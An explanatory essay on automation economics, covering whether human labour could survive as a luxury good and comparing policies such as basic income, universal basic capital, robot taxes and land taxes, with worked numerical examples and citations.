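People may keep some work because customers insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since spectators come to see a person struggle and win. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI imitated the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

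Even a small demand for human work could keep wages high. In the economy that produces 10,000, suppose people spend 5% of their income on things that only a person can provide. The worker would earn about 500, five times as much as before, although labour's share would be only 5%. But the money might not be spread evenly among workers, since one singer can entertain millions.

According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. The essay examines whether labour could avoid this if human work is a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer.

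Ray and Mookherjee think that labour could keep its share of income, but that this would be difficult. Wages in jobs like live music or handmade pottery would rise as the rest of the economy grew, so concerts and pots would become very expensive compared with what robots make. If the price of a concert rises tenfold and people go a fifth as often, they spend twice as much on concerts, but if they go a twentieth as often, they spend half as much and musicians' share of income shrinks. For labour's share to survive, people would have to keep shifting their spending towards whatever robots can't yet make. Even if labour's share fell towards zero, wages could still grow without limit as long as people remained very productive compared with robots in some jobs.

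### Living on something other than wages

In the example without scarce land, the economy produces 10,000 per worker, and each worker earns a wage of 100. A worker who also owns an average share of the machines has a total income of 10,000, while one who owns a hundredth of that share has 199. Many people would be closer to the second case. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, says that 40% of Americans have no meaningful investments in capital markets (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*).

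Governments could redistribute the income, but most of their own revenue comes from taxes on labour. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this revenue may shrink just when people need help most. The main proposals affect workers and investment differently:

| Policy | Workers' income | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from a tax on capital income | Rises, and keeps up if the payment grows with capital income | Falls if owners save less or move their capital abroad |
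| Giving everyone a share of capital | Rises automatically as capital income grows | Depends on how the government obtains the shares |
| Tax on each robot | Wages rise only where more robots would lower them | Firms buy fewer robots |

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In the example, a 10% tax on the machines' income would raise 990 per worker, almost ten times the wage. If the payment stayed at 990 while the economy kept growing, it would soon matter little, so Growiec and colleagues recommend tying it to capital income.

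High taxes on capital can also hurt workers. *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2023) models an economy in which workers own no capital but have enough votes to set the taxes. They choose low taxes on capital while automation is spreading and higher taxes once it has finished. The low taxes speed up investment, which raises workers' wages and the payments they receive later. Compared with fixed taxes, this policy raises workers' gain from automation, measured as an increase in consumption, only from 24.6% to 26.1%, while owners' gain rises from 57.7% to 84.5%.

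Under universal basic capital, everyone would own a share of the economy's capital and live partly on the returns. A public fund that owned 10% of the machines would pay out the same 990 as the tax. Growiec and colleagues consider universal basic capital the most direct way to reduce inequality, provided that people can't sell their shares, because sales could concentrate ownership again. Investment need not fall if the fund buys its shares at the market price, but somebody has to pay for them. If the government makes firms hand over the shares, investors will expect to lose part of any future profit, much as they would under a tax.

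*The AI Layoff Trap* distinguishes a robot tax, which changes a firm's decision to automate, from a profit tax, which may not. If replacing a worker saves a firm 20, a 25% tax on profit still leaves it 15 better off, so it automates anyway. A tax of 25 on the robot would turn that saving into a loss of 5.

Whether the tax helps workers depends on what else is scarce. In the example without land, the wage is 100 however many machines there are, so fewer robots would only shrink the economy. In the example with land, a tax that kept machine work at 49 units instead of 99 would raise the wage by 15% but reduce output by 43%. Without the tax, giving workers a small part of the extra output would help them more than the higher wage.

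The case for a robot tax is stronger before full automation. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises research that favours taxing robots while displaced workers can't yet move to other jobs. It also cites Thümmel, who found that governments should subsidise robots at first and tax them later, when they are cheaper and inequality has grown. Atolia and colleagues disagree. In their model, workers never choose to tax robots more heavily than other capital.

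Other taxes might discourage investment less. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want governments to tax services that people consume but not equipment that produces more goods. The tax would then fall on a robot that cleans a private house but not on one that builds a factory. A land tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land, and owners couldn't move their land abroad. It would raise little money today, but landowners' income grows from 50 to 1,143 in the example with scarce land.

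Trammell suspects that full automation could make governments more willing to redistribute. Heavy taxes today can discourage productive people from working, but taxing a robot's owner would not make the robot work less.

Owners can still move robots to another country, so most of these policies would work better if governments cooperated. Countries whose robots belong to foreigners would struggle most, because the profits would go abroad. Poor countries could also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, concludes that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous.
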